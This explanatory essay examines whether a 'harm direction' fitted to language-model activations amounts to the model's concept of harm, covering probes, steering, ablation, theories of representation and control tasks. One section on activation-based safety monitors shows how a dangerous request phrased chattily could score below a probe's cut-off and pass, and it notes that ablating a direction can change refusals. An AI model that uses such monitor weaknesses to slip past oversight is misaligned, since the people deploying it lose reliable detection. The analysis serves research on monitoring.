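# When an Activation Direction Counts as a Model's Concept of Harm

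## Activation directions, probes and the name harm

A harm direction is a vector that separates harmful text from harmless text using a large language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. To make one, researchers run the model on examples of both kinds, record the activations, and find a direction along which harmful text tends to score higher than harmless text. Researchers use these vectors to study the effects of safety training and to change how a model responds, and companies use them to monitor deployed models for misuse.

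"Harm direction" can mean a vector fitted to prompts labelled harmful and harmless or, more ambitiously, the model's own concept of harm. Both senses are applied to vectors computed in nearly the same way. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the first sense. It describes compiling the two sets of prompts, recording the activations and treating the resulting vector as an estimate of the harm direction. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the second, writing that such a vector "encodes the model's internal recognition of harmful content".

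Researchers also apply the name to directions computed from different kinds of text. Karlekar and colleagues use prompts meant to draw harmful output from a model. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) splits the model's own responses by a judge's harmfulness score and labels the difference between the two groups' average activations the "harmful behavior direction". A vector that separates harmful requests, such as a request for a poison recipe, from harmless ones may not separate answers that contain such a recipe from harmless answers.

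### Activations and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a list of numbers called an activation. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A model with 32 layers produces 640 of these lists for a 20-token prompt, so "the activation" for a prompt means the list at a chosen layer and position. Many researchers choose the last token because each position draws only on the text up to that point, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt.

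The activation usually comes from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as the initial encoding of the tokens plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have contributed:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention output of layer k + feed-forward output of layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ

The attention part of a layer moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward part transforms the information at each position separately. Each layer's output is added to a running sum and stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An activation can therefore contain information from earlier layers that no later layer uses.

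The individual entries of the residual stream have no special role in its design. Rotating the whole space, and rotating the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions rather than in single entries. A direction is a unit vector in activation space, which means a list with as many entries as the activation, scaled to length 1. An activation's score on a direction is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

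### Fitting a direction and reading a score

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. The average activation is (4, 5) over a set of harmful prompts and (1, 1) over a set of harmless prompts. The difference of means is the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. Subtracting gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

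The harmful average scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 on this direction, and the harmless average scores 1.4. The midpoint, 3.9, is a natural cut-off. A new prompt with activation (2, 4) scores 1.2 + 3.2 = 4.4, which is above 3.9, so the rule labels it harmful.

This rule is a simple probe. A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from the activations of a frozen model, one whose own weights stay fixed. A common choice is logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and constant −3.9, the new activation gives 4.4 − 3.9 = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.62 that the prompt is harmful. In practice the weights come from training, and dividing the weight vector by its length gives another candidate for the harm direction.

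Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different candidate directions. The difference of means depends only on the group averages, while logistic regression also depends on the spread within each group. If the second entry varied widely within both groups, logistic regression would give more weight to the first entry, and the difference of means would stay at (0.6, 0.8).

A property's decodability is how well a probe can predict it from activations. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose the harmful average came from three prompts with activations (5, 6), (5, 7) and (2, 2), and the harmless average from three with (3, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The harmful prompts score 7.8, 8.6 and 2.8, and the harmless ones 3.4, 0.8 and 0. The harmful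 prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt; the exception is 2.8 against 3.4. The AUROC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, which here is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* applies the same formula to hospital patients.

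That count does not depend on a cut-off. The rule labels five of the six prompts correctly with the cut-off at 3.9. It would label only four correctly at 3.1, but the AUROC would still be 0.89. A system that blocks conversations needs a cut-off, so a high AUROC alone does not determine how many false alarms its users will get.

Difference of means and logistic regression will both return a vector whatever the labels mean. Someone could sort prompts by the weekday on which people wrote them, subtract one group's average activation from the other's, and call the resulting unit vector the Tuesday direction. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A researcher shows the model text related to a concept, collects activations at a chosen layer and token position, and uses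 them to compute a "concept operator", often a vector, that is supposed to capture how the model represents the concept. The paper says this approach assumes that the model represents the concept in the first place. Because the method starts from that assumption, getting a vector from it is not evidence that the model represents the concept.

### Changing an activation

Researchers can also use a direction to change a model's activations while it runs. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction, replacing the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. In ablation, they remove the activation's component along the direction, replacing h with h − (h·v)v. The remaining layers then run on the altered activation, and the researchers compare the output with what the model would have produced without the change.

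The new activation (2, 4) shows what each operation does. Because v has length 1, adding αv raises the score by exactly α.

| Operation on (2, 4) | Resulting activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 4) | 4.4 |
| Steering with α = 2 | (3.2, 5.6) | 6.4 |
| Steering with α = −3 | (0.2, 1.6) | 1.4 |
| Ablation | (−0.64, 0.48) | 0 |

Steering with α = 2 moves the activation to (3.2, 5.6), which has the same score as the average harmful prompt, (4, 5), but is a different point. Ablation subtracts 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52) and leaves a score of zero. The average harmless prompt scores 1.4, so an ablated activation does not look like typical harmless text. Karlekar and colleagues put both operations into one formula, which replaces the current score along the direction with a chosen one. A researcher who wanted the activation to score like harmless text would choose 1.4 instead of 0.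 Ablation also moves both group averages to (0.16, −0.12), so they no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones at that layer and position.

The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, supports both scoring and steering along one line. If it holds, the score measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction changes behaviour to match. As of 2026, the strong version, which covers every concept, has clear counterexamples, such as the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A model can also use both curved and straight arrangements. The model in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) represents numbers on a curved surface but relies on a single straight direction to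 compare them.

Researchers therefore have to establish case by case whether harm fits the hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a claim is well defined only relative to a particular model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. The sentence "this model has a harm direction" doesn't specify the location, the dataset or what counts as harm.

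### Four claims under one name

Someone who calls a vector the model's concept of harm makes four claims at once:

1. Harm can be read off the activations: a probe predicts the harmful label better than guessing would.
2. The probe reads harm, and not something that accompanies harm in the data.
3. The model uses what the probe reads when it produces its output.
4. What the model uses is about harm.

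The two-dimensional example can satisfy some of these and fail others. Suppose the first entry of the activation rises with the danger of a request, and the second with how bluntly it demands step-by-step instructions. Suppose also that the harmful prompts were mostly blunt demands of this kind and the harmless ones mostly small talk. The direction (0.6, 0.8) then puts more weight on phrasing than on danger. The activation (2, 4) could belong to a request for a bread recipe, with 3.2 of its 4.4 points coming from its wording. The probe would still predict the label well on prompts like those in the fitting data, because phrasing and danger go together there.

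The same confusion can arise with real datasets. Chua and colleagues compute their harm direction from 300 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 300 harmless prompts in UltraChat. Different people assembled these collections for different purposes, so the prompts can differ in length, wording and subject as well as harmfulness, and the difference of means reflects all of these differences.

Even if a probe did read only danger, the model might not use that information. An early layer could compute how dangerous a request is and later layers could ignore the result, but a probe would still find it in the running sum. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which a linear probe tests, from its use, which requires an intervention to test, and they complain that the literature often conflates the two. The complaint applies well to the harm direction, because the same vector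 can serve as a probe in one experiment and as a steering vector in the next, and success in either role tends to be taken as support for the same name.

Evidence that a model uses a direction does not establish what the direction represents. If the model declines the request behind (2, 4) but answers it once a researcher ablates the direction, then something along the direction influenced the answer. But the direction in this example mixes danger with phrasing, and ablation removes both, so the model might have declined because of the wording. A direction might also carry little more than a readiness to decline. It would then be better called a refusal direction, which is a direction whose addition or removal changes whether the model declines a request. The claim that an internal state is about harm needs separate criteria for what the state represents, which neither a probe score nor a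 change in behaviour provides.

### What a monitor inherits from the name

Researchers first used probes as a diagnostic tool, to find out what information a frozen model's activations contain and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have since turned them into safety monitors, which score a deployed model's inputs, activations or outputs and trigger a review or a block. For instance, the probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reads the activations at every token while the model is generating and produces what the paper calls a harm score. Probes are appealing largely because they are fast and need little extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations and no second model has to read the text.

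For some purposes, someone running such a monitor doesn't need most of the four claims. Barez and colleagues consider detection a proper use of probes even when nobody has shown that the model depends on the information, because a safety filter has to flag danger but doesn't have to explain it. A probe that relies on phrasing will still flag roughly the right conversations if new prompts resemble those the engineers used to fit it.

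However, traffic changes, and people who want to get past a filter change their wording on purpose. A monitor built on the example, with its cut-off at 3.9, flags the bread recipe, which scores 4.4. It passes a dangerous request in a chatty tone, with activation (4, 1), which scores 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2, although the first entry, which tracks danger, is as high as in the average harmful prompt. An operator has no reason to expect either error, or to test for it before deployment, without knowing that the score may partly measure phrasing.

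The remaining claims matter when people draw conclusions about the model as well as its traffic. A developer who plans to ablate the direction, or to train the model so that a high score leads to a refusal, assumes that the model uses the information the probe detects. An investigator who looks at the score of 3.2 after an incident and reports that the model failed to recognise the request as harmful makes the stronger assumption that the direction carries the model's own assessment of harm, which a probe's success at sorting labelled prompts does not establish.

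## What a direction must do to represent harm

The investigator who takes a score of 3.2 to mean that the model failed to recognise a dangerous request relies on an argument that usually goes unstated. The argument is that a probe predicts the harmful label from the activations, so the activations carry information about harm, so the model represents harm. If the probe succeeds on new examples, we can infer that the activations carry information about harm. But to infer that the model represents harm, we must also assume that it extracts information from its activations in roughly the way the probe does.

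### The argument from decoding

Neuroscientists have used the same argument for years. They show volunteers two kinds of image, record activity in a brain region, and train a linear classifier to tell from the recording which kind they saw. If the classifier succeeds, they often conclude that the region represents the difference. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. In their reconstruction, the case for it is that neurons probably combine incoming signals through something like weighted sums, and a linear classifier also computes a weighted sum, so whatever the classifier can extract should be available to the brain as well.

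That defence carries over easily to language models, whose layers begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream's entries. But it shows only that a later layer could compute the probe's score. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they use any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain doesn't use. In one of their examples, a brain-scanning experiment decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex, V1, and only 65% from V5/MT+, even though V5/MT+ specialises in motion and fewer than half of V1's neurons are sensitive to it. Ranking the regions by decoding accuracy would therefore put them in the wrong order. Decoding can also miss information that a region represents. Scans of one part of the macaque brain did not reveal which face the animal was looking at, although recordings from single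 neurons there showed that the region strongly represents this information.

Some of this trouble comes from the scanner, which blurs together the activity of many neurons. Researchers can read a model's activations exactly, which removes that source of error. But a classifier can still use any information that helps it predict the labels, and activations preserve much of the text. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes them as relatively lossless encodings of the input. A probe may therefore be able to predict almost anything that correlates with the text, and the experimenter's labels determine what it looks for. Control tasks, which give the probe random labels, measure how much it can learn by itself, but they do not show which property of the text it has picked up.

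A probe can also construct a property that the model never computes. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* shows this with a simulation that successfully decodes numbers stored in binary using features of their decimal form. Decoding works because the two systems map systematically onto each other, even though they represent numbers differently. Similarly, a model might track whether a request mentions weapons and, separately, whether it asks for instructions. A probe that adds the two could predict the harmful label well, even if no later part of the model combines them.

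Showing that the probe's score also predicts which requests the model declines is not enough to repair the argument, because the model may not use the score. Ritchie and colleagues make the same point about brains, where a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without being the source of that information. They see more promise in predicting behaviour in finer detail. In two experiments, people categorised an object faster when the brain activity it evoked lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard psychological model of decisions predicts. A comparable result for harm would be a model that declines more consistently, over repeated attempts, the further a request scores above the cut-off. That would be better evidence than a match between two yes-or-no labels, though both could still follow from a shared cause.

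### Harding's three criteria

Neuroscientists who study decoding often define representation more strictly than the dictum does. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) hold that a pattern of activity represents something only if it serves to convey information about that thing to other regions, which use the information to produce successful behaviour. Harding turns requirements of this kind into tests for language models.

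She cuts the model in two at the activation under study. The encoder is everything before the cut, and it turns an input s into an activation h(s). The decoder is everything after it, and it turns h(s) into an output. The model performs a task, which Harding defines as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The activations for all those inputs represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

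- **Information:** the activations carry information about Z.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z for some input.

Harding takes the criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory, without claiming they are strictly necessary and sufficient. In the case of harm, Z is whether a request is harmful. The task could be responding to requests, where a good output helps with harmless requests and declines harmful ones.

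Harding measures information as the uncertainty about the label that the activation removes:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the prompts are harmful, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for giving low probability to the right label, can't be lower than H(Z | h), so an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the label. A worse probe would give a weaker guarantee, but it wouldn't show that the information is missing. The calculation doesn't depend on what the label means. If every harmful prompt in the data is blunt and every harmless one is chatty, the same 0.7 bits are equally information about bluntness.

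Harding says a model uses an activation's information about harm if the model's output would get worse when the activation was made less informative about harm to the decoder and otherwise left unchanged. Leaving everything else unchanged is hard because the same activations carry information about many properties, such as danger and phrasing in the two-dimensional example. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give about the same predictions before and after the change. Experimenters can only approximate this requirement because they cannot fit a probe for every property.

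Misrepresentation differs both from having no representation and from a mistake by the probe. The dangerous request whose chatty tone puts its score below the cut-off could involve either misrepresentation or a probe error. If later layers rely only on the entry that tracks danger and the model declines, only the probe was wrong. But later layers might instead treat the request as harmless, so that the model answers it. Harding's test for this second case is to correct the activation, shifting it so that good probes for harm move towards the true label while probes for other properties don't change. If the model then declines, the original activation misrepresented the request. The investigator needs a result like this to support the report that the model failed to recognise the danger, because a low score is consistent with both cases.

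### An objection to the misrepresentation criterion

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with much of this but leaves out misrepresentation. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. He claims only that these four conditions are jointly sufficient.

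Yetman objects to Harding's reason for her criterion, which is that representation explains a system's successes and misrepresentation explains its failures. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they line up its compass the wrong way round. A driver whose map is correct only about the highways will do very well by staying on them. Yetman concludes from these cases that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and does not belong among the criteria. He adds that knowledge is a representational state and yet, by definition, cannot be false.

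The map examples do raise a problem for Harding's test. Someone could fine-tune a model to help with every request its activations mark as dangerous and decline all others. If an activation wrongly marks a dangerous request as safe, the model declines it. Correcting the activation would make the model help, which is a worse output, so the test would find no misrepresentation even though there plainly is one.

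However, the criterion requires only that error be possible, and the examples are consistent with that. The highway map works as a counterexample because the rest of it is wrong about Toronto, so it misrepresents the city. The argument from knowledge is also weak. People call a state knowledge partly because it is true, and if the world had been different, they would have called the same state a false belief.

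There is also a practical reason to keep the criterion for harm. Suppose a model's activation scores high along the direction on a request to kill a stuck computer process, and the model declines. The activation is a mistake if it represents danger, but correct if it represents only that the model is about to decline. Saying what the direction represents therefore requires saying which activations would count as mistakes.

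### The vehicle and its possible contents

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or computational thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it is about. In a written sentence, the ink is the vehicle and the meaning is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers who study model internals use the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in activation space and sometimes a property of the input. The term "harm direction" can cause the same confusion, because a vector is easy to specify exactly, which can make the word "harm" seem precise too.

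The vector is the same for every prompt, so it cannot be the vehicle that marks one prompt as harmful and another as harmless. The component of each activation along the vector is a better candidate because it varies between prompts. However, Harding argues that an individual activation carries information only as part of a pattern and relative to a way of decoding it. For example, a component of 4.4 is informative only because harmful prompts average 6.4 and harmless ones 1.4.

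What the direction represents is harder to determine. A harm direction built in the usual way could represent at least five things: that the topic is dangerous, that the user means harm, that someone is likely to get hurt, that the request violates the developer's policy, or that the model will refuse. The prompts below distinguish these possibilities. The last column describes an imaginary model that refuses any request containing the word "kill" and never refuses one for infringing copyright.

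| Request | Dangerous topic | Malicious intent | Likely injury | Breach of policy | Model declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poison recipe to kill a colleague | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Why bleach and ammonia must not be mixed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A voodoo doll pattern, to curse a hated boss | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| How much honey to give a two-month-old baby | No | No | Yes | No | No |
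| The full lyrics of a current hit song | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| How to kill a stuck computer process | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A birthday message for a friend | No | No | No | No | No |

If a dataset were made up of requests like the poison recipe and the birthday message, all five contents would give the same labels, so a direction fitted to it would be equally good evidence for each. Yetman describes a real case. Levinstein and Herrmann fitted probes to a LLaMA model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did well on the original kinds of statement, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, and some did worse than chance. They had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the training statements.

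The last column of the table also differs in kind from the others. A state that represents danger describes the request, and is wrong if the request is safe. A state whose content is "decline this" works more like an instruction, which can be unwise or ignored but not false. Yetman limits his account to descriptive representations. A model's concept of harm would have to include a descriptive representation, so a direction that only triggers refusals would not qualify, even if it did so reliably.

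### What fixes the content

Choosing between such candidates is an old problem in the philosophy of mind. Causal theories of content start from the idea that a mental state is about dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox in poor light can cause the same state. Intuitively, the state means *dog* and is mistaken when the fox causes it, but the causal facts fit equally well with a state that means *dog or fox* and is correct both times. This is the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor.

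The bluntly worded request for a bread recipe, which scores above the cut-off, raises the same problem. Its score is an error if the direction represents danger, but not if it represents *dangerous or bluntly worded*. A researcher who calls the direction a harm direction and explains each such score as an error has assumed that the direction represents danger.

One proposed solution counts only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light. For a language model, normal conditions would presumably mean prompts like those in training, but if dangerous requests in training were usually blunt, this restriction would not separate danger from bluntness. Fodor suggested checking which causal link depends on the other. If a state represents dogs, foxes trigger it only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still trigger it if foxes did not. Fred Dretske added function to an information-based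 account, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, not everything that sets it off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of these approaches is generally accepted.

A related difficulty is explaining why a state represents something in the world and not a closer cause of that state. Dogs cause a state by way of images on the retina, and a theory has to explain why the state is about the dogs and not the images. A language model receives only tokens, so a theory has to explain why one of its states would be about injury and not about words that mention injury. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call the task of solving both problems together "the hard problem" for theories that rely purely on probabilities and causes.

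Of the accounts that appeal to function, Shea's in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) applies most directly to trained systems. He starts with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that natural selection or learning has stabilised. A component represents a condition if it carries information about that condition, and if carrying this information directly explains how the system achieves those outcomes. The component does not represent a condition that is relevant to the outcomes only because it correlates with something else.

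Suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding it for declining requests that annotators marked as violating the company's guidelines. Learning stabilises the habit of declining such requests. Detecting bluntness helped the model during training only because the marked requests tended to be blunt, so bluntness does not directly explain the model's success. On Shea's approach, activation on a blunt request for a bread recipe therefore counts as an error, which is the answer most people would want.

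The same reasoning counts against the name "harm". The annotators followed the guidelines, so breach of policy most directly explains the model's rewards. Tracking likely injury helped the model earn rewards because the guidelines mostly forbid things that injure people, much as tracking bluntness helped because dangerous requests were mostly blunt. On Shea's account, the answer would be different for a state that formed earlier, while the model was learning to predict human writing. Information about what injures people could directly help the model predict, for instance, how a story about a poisoning continues. Harding notes that the different stages of training complicate the question of which task a model has learned. Whether a direction already exists before safety training is therefore evidence about what it represents.

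What a direction represents may also depend partly on how we choose to describe what training achieved. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that Shea's account has an unacknowledged pragmatic element, and Shea has replied to her. The objection has some force in the case of harm, because "declining what annotators mark" and "avoiding injury to people" both reasonably describe what the training achieved, but they support different answers about what the direction represents. Harding accepts that when two properties correlate in the training data and no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which one the model represents. The accurate report is then that the direction represents danger or something that accompanied it in training.

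### What a concept needs beyond a representation

Calling the direction a concept of harm claims more than that it represents harm. A thermostat has a state that carries information about temperature, drives its behaviour and can be wrong, but few people would say it has a concept of temperature. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) describe concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, with roles in categorisation, inference, memory, learning and decision-making. They list three main views of what a concept is: a mental representation, an ability or an abstract object. A pattern in a model's activations could be a concept only on the first view. On the second, the ability to think about harm would belong to the model as a whole, and a pattern could at most be part of what makes that ability possible.

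Many theorists also require that concepts combine freely, a condition that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces to Gareth Evans's 1982 generality constraint. Someone who can think that Ann is kind and that Bob is tall should also be able to think that Ann is tall. Similarly, a model's representation of harm should combine with its representations of people, times, quantities and negation. The model should be able to distinguish a drug that harms bacteria and helps the patient from one that does the reverse, and both from a drug that would have harmed the patient at a higher dose. A single score at the last token of a prompt cannot represent these differences. The score might be part of a larger structure that does, but a researcher would have to find the rest of it.

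A direction must also play a role in the model's inferences. If a model represents that a dose would harm a child, that state should help it conclude that the parent needs a warning, that a smaller dose may be safer, and that someone who gave the dose knowingly did wrong. Yetman's main objection to tying representation to one task supports this requirement. A map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city, not just one route. By the same standard, a state that only affects whether the model declines a request has a weak claim to be a concept of harm. Its claim would be stronger if it also affected how the model summarised a court case or advised on storing bleach.

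Fodor disputes that such abilities amount to having a concept. In *Having Concepts*, he argues against the view that to have a concept is to be able to sort the things it applies to from the things it doesn't, or to accept certain inferences involving it. He thinks it means being able to think about those things as such. If he is right, then sorting harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is all that a probe demonstrates, is the wrong kind of evidence. But his account is hard to test experimentally, while researchers can at least look for recombination and inference. Yetman takes no position on whether the representations he finds in language models are concepts.

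### Whose harm, and how many kinds

All of these tests require a fact about whether a request is harmful. Harding's definition of misrepresentation, for instance, compares an activation with the true label. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, studied how far people agree on that label. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and used an algorithm to select 150 with an emphasis on borderline cases. Then 100 people in the United States each rated all 150 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

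Average ratings rose with the intended level of harm, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Raters disagreed most about prompts from the middle of the scale upwards, at intended levels of 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided them was a question about which tools or objects appear most often in self-harm incidents documented in the academic literature. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained about 27% of the variance in ratings. The raters' own traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included interactions between traits. Raters with more experience of toxic behaviour online tended to give higher ratings, while those who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones.

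These figures suggest that people share much of their idea of harm, since a prompt's content affects ratings much more than the rater's recorded traits do. But individual differences are still large enough to help predict ratings. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 examples of one person's ratings, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average, compared with about 25 when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. The study deliberately over-sampled borderline prompts, so it does not show how often people would disagree about ordinary ones, and it covers only English prompts and American raters.

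Fitting a direction to obvious extremes, such as poison recipes and birthday messages, avoids most of this disagreement until the direction is used on borderline prompts. A cut-off midway between the two groups' averages then classifies every borderline case, although nobody judged where the line should fall. Harding's definition allows the true label to be a distribution, so a researcher could label a prompt 60% harmful if 60% of raters called it harmful. The property being represented would then be how a particular group of people judges requests, and a researcher who claimed that the model misrepresents harm would have to name the group.

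Harm may also be several things. Fraud, racial hatred and bomb-making have different victims and mechanisms, and a model could represent each without representing what they have in common. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for the common element by fitting a separate linear probe for each of 55 categories of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each category they used 10 harmful prompts, with 10 ordinary instructions as the harmless baseline. They then measured how many dimensions the 55 probe directions occupy using effective rank, the smallest number of components that accounts for a chosen share of the vectors' total squared size.

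With the share set at 95%, the effective rank was 1 in every layer but one, meaning that the 55 directions lay almost along a single line. The model may represent harm as one thing, but the study's design could also explain this result. Every probe separated its category from the same kind of baseline, so it could use whatever distinguishes the harmful question set from ordinary instructions, including style and format.

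A part shared by all the probe vectors can dominate the effective rank. Suppose each of the 55 vectors is the sum of a shared part of length 5 and a part of length 1 unique to its category, all at right angles to one another. The squared size along the shared direction is 55 × 25 + 1 = 1,376, which is 96% of the total, 55 × 26 = 1,430. The effective rank at 95% is therefore 1, even though the model has a distinct direction for each of the 55 kinds of harm. It would be 1 whether the shared part represented harm or the format of the questions.

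Other findings in the study suggest that the shared part is not purely harm. Shah and colleagues combined the probes into one classifier and tested it on a different set of harmful prompts and on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy averaged 65% across layers, or 60% for probes fitted to the residual stream, compared with 50% for guessing. They also listed the words that most strongly triggered individual probes. The top ten for weapons at layer 16 included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", and nine of the ten also appeared in the list for data theft at layer 19.

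The researchers then removed each probe's direction from the activations and fitted new probes to what was left. The new probes also reached high accuracy, so no category's information was confined to a single direction. This helps to explain why removing all 55 directions from five of the model's layers did not reduce its share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts, which went from 89% to 91%. Either the model does not use these directions to recognise harmful requests, or it can get the same information from elsewhere in its activations.

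## What a high probe score shows, and the controls it needs

If a probe predicts the harmful label with 97% accuracy, some of that accuracy may come from the probe, which has its own parameters and learns from labelled examples. Some may come from the wording of the prompts, which the activations would largely preserve even if the model had no concept of harm. Researchers estimate these contributions by repeating the procedure where there is no concept to find, such as with random labels or an untrained network, and comparing the scores.

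### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the best-known comparison of this kind. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation. They then built a control task from the same text:

1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Give each word a random label from the same 45 parts of speech. "Dog" might become a preposition.
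3. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and test it on new sentences, where "dog" still counts as a preposition in every context.

Nothing about grammar determines these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity compares the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
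|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A probe with a hidden layer is a small neural network, which can combine parts of an activation in ways that a weighted sum cannot. With 1,000 units, it scored a tenth of a point higher than a linear probe on the real grammar task and more than 21 points higher on the control task, so its slight advantage in grammar may come from extra capacity. It also tended to mislabel singular names ending in "s", such as "Cara Operations Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it had detected signs of a plural and of a proper name separately and then combined them.

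Selectivity also depends on the activations. With the same probe design and the same kind of labels, the linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer but 65.2% on its second, presumably because words are harder to identify from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this as an objection, rejecting the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Its method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it look less selective than the alternatives, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

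### Why the random labels follow the words

If the researchers had shuffled the labels freely, "dog" could have been labelled a verb in one sentence and a preposition in the next. The control probe could have memorised its training examples, but this would not have helped it with new sentences, so it would have scored at chance whatever its size.

In recent papers that use free shuffling, control accuracy is close to chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task for 13 models, and accuracy fell to an average of 0.332. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences and found control accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502 on a two-way task where its real probes scored almost 1. Selectivity computed this way is accuracy minus chance, so it ranks probes in the same order as accuracy does.

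Free shuffling can still catch some faults. If 90% of the prompts in a dataset are harmless, a probe that always answers "harmless" is 90% accurate, and a control probe trained on shuffled labels will match it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the control to check that a score doesn't come from label balance or the fitting procedure alone. *Knowing Before Answering* concludes from its control that its probe depends on meaningful labels and does more than separate arbitrary classes. The result doesn't support that, because a probe that had memorised an arbitrary label for each topic would also fall to chance once the labels were shuffled freely.

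Hewitt and Liang give each word an arbitrary label that stays the same in training and test, so a probe can memorise labels in training and use them on the test set. They expect a control task score no higher than the share of test words that appeared in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

### Random labels for whole prompts

A harm probe usually reads one activation per prompt, and prompts seldom repeat, so random labels assigned to individual prompts cannot carry over from training to test. A control task for harm can instead assign random labels to topics, templates or source datasets, which do recur.

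Suppose a dataset covers 40 topics, such as household chemicals and passwords, with 50 prompts on each. A researcher picks 20 topics at random and labels every prompt on those topics positive and the rest negative. The control probe trains on 40 prompts from each topic and is tested on the other ten. If the harm probe scores 96% and the control probe 90%, selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is only 6 points. Recognising topics could account for most of the harm probe's success if the harm labels also depend on topic.

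Using a linear probe does less to prevent memorisation here than it did for Hewitt and Liang. Their probe had to memorise labels for thousands of words from activations with about a thousand entries. Here there are only 40 topics and the activations have thousands of entries, so some hyperplane will separate the topic averages under almost any assignment of labels.

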